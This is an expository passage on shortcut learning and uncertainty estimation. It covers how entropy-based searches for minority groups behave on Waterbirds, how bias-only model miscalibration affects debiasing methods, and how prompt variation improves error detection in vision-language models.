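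Unequal group sizes can produce a respectable lift without any conflict between cues. Consider a classifier whose output depends only on the background and equals the share of waterbirds on that background in the Waterbirds training set. It would output 1.6% for land and 85% for water, so the entropy would be 0.12 bits for every land picture and 0.61 bits for every water picture. Flagging the water pictures would give a list of 1,241 images, 184 of which are landbirds on water. Recall would be 77% and lift would be 3, but the list would contain no waterbirds on land. Tamkin and colleagues tested a network without pretraining that over-selected water backgrounds, and it may have behaved similarly.

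Lift computed over both minority groups combined can hide this, so reporting recall for each group is safer. Ranking images separately within each class would reduce the effect of class size but not the effect of variety within a class, and on training data it uses the labels.

In principle, mutual information should remove some of the false alarms. Ambiguous images and random label noise make every ensemble member's prediction uncertain, so they mainly raise expected entropy. But members can also disagree about a rare or varied class because they had few similar examples to learn from, and mutual information doesn't distinguish this from disagreement caused by conflicting cues.

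Predictive entropy also has an upper limit, so when one of its two parts is large, the other must be small. With two classes, the limit is 1 bit, so a blurred picture with an expected entropy of 0.8 bits has a mutual information of at most 0.2 bits, even if it belongs to a minority group. Wimmer and colleagues argue more generally that this limit makes the two parts depend on each other when data are finite. They also cite two studies from 2024 that found splitting entropy this way ineffective in practice.

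### Miscalibrated probabilities

A classifier is well calibrated if, among predictions it makes with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. Calibration does not guarantee a useful signal. The imaginary classifier that uses only backgrounds is perfectly calibrated on the Waterbirds training set, yet it predicts the wrong label with 98% confidence for every waterbird on land.

Calibration matters more for methods that use the probabilities themselves, as Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, showed for language tasks. These methods first train a bias-only model, which sees only the shortcut. For fact checking, it might read a claim without the evidence. They then train a main model to learn whatever the bias-only model does not explain. If the core feature $x_c$ and the shortcut $x_s$ are independent within each class,

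$$P(y\mid x) \propto \frac{P(y\mid x_c)\,P(y\mid x_s)}{P(y)},$$

so dividing out the shortcut's contribution leaves the core feature's.

Suppose there are two equally common classes and the shortcut favours one of them with a true probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. The core feature favours the same class at 75%, or 3 to 1, so the combined odds are 57 to 1. If the bias-only model gives 99% instead of 95%, the method divides the combined odds by 99 instead of 19. The main model then has odds of 0.58 to 1, or a probability of 37%, and predicts the wrong class. If the core feature favoured the class at 99%, the same error would leave the main model at 95%, and its prediction would still be right. Miscalibration is therefore most harmful when the core feature is uncertain.

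During training, the main model multiplies its probabilities by those of the bias-only model. Xiong and colleagues prove that the main model's accuracy declines as the bias-only model's calibration error grows beyond a threshold. They then tried to correct this error with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number, and Dirichlet calibration, which fits a more flexible transformation. The table gives the bias-only model's average calibration error and the main model's accuracy on test data designed so that the shortcut fails.

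| Task and shortcut | Measure | Uncorrected | Temperature | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, wording of the claim | Calibration error | 7.1% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| | Accuracy | 62.0% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Inference, words shared by two sentences | Calibration error | 9.8% | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| | Accuracy | 68.1% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Inference, shortcut not specified | Calibration error | 7.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
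| | Accuracy | 69.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |

The gains on the inference tasks are within the variation between runs, which reached 3.4 points. Dirichlet calibration also made the bias-only models more accurate, so its larger gains may not come from calibration alone. The improvements on image classification were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the classes in image data are less open to dispute, which fits the calculation above.

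For a single network with two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve a search that ranks images by entropy. It divides every score by the same number, which changes the entropies but not their order, so a confident error stays at the bottom of the list. It does change which images pass a fixed entropy cut-off. Training can also lower the entropies by enlarging the scores. Doubling the weights in the two-cue model from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 lowers the entropy of an image with conflicting cues from 0.84 to 0.53 bits, though that image still ranks above one with aligned cues.

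### Uncertainty in vision-language models

Shortcuts can also distort the uncertainty of models that answer questions about images. Liu, Wang and He studied GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025). They gave the models 2,000 images from two data sets, with two true and two false descriptions of each image, and asked for one true description. The shortcuts were features of the prompt that should not matter, such as the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, and the shape or orientation of the image.

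They compared a model's entropy under a single prompt with its entropy after averaging its probabilities over ten varied prompts. Uncertainty about which descriptions were true tended to look lower under the single prompt, especially when the model's averaged confidence in the true descriptions was low. This is partly because the entropy of an average cannot be less than the average entropy. The difference between the two is the mutual information defined earlier, with prompts in place of ensemble members, and it is small when the model is nearly certain of the same answer under every prompt.

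The effect on error detection is more informative. The table gives GPT-4o's AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one.

| Prompts | Number of queries | VL-Checklist | CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| The same prompt repeated | 10 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Reworded questions | 10 | 0.778 | 0.644 |
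| Reworded questions, reordered and relabelled options | 30 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| Resized, rotated and noisy images | 30 | 0.770 | 0.629 |

Repeating one prompt barely helped, just as adding ensemble members does not help if they all share a shortcut. Varying the irrelevant features helped, even with the same number of queries, but Liu, Wang and He had to know which features were irrelevant and be able to change them. That is easy with the order of options but much harder with a shortcut that nobody has identified, which is the usual situation when people use entropy to find a minority group.
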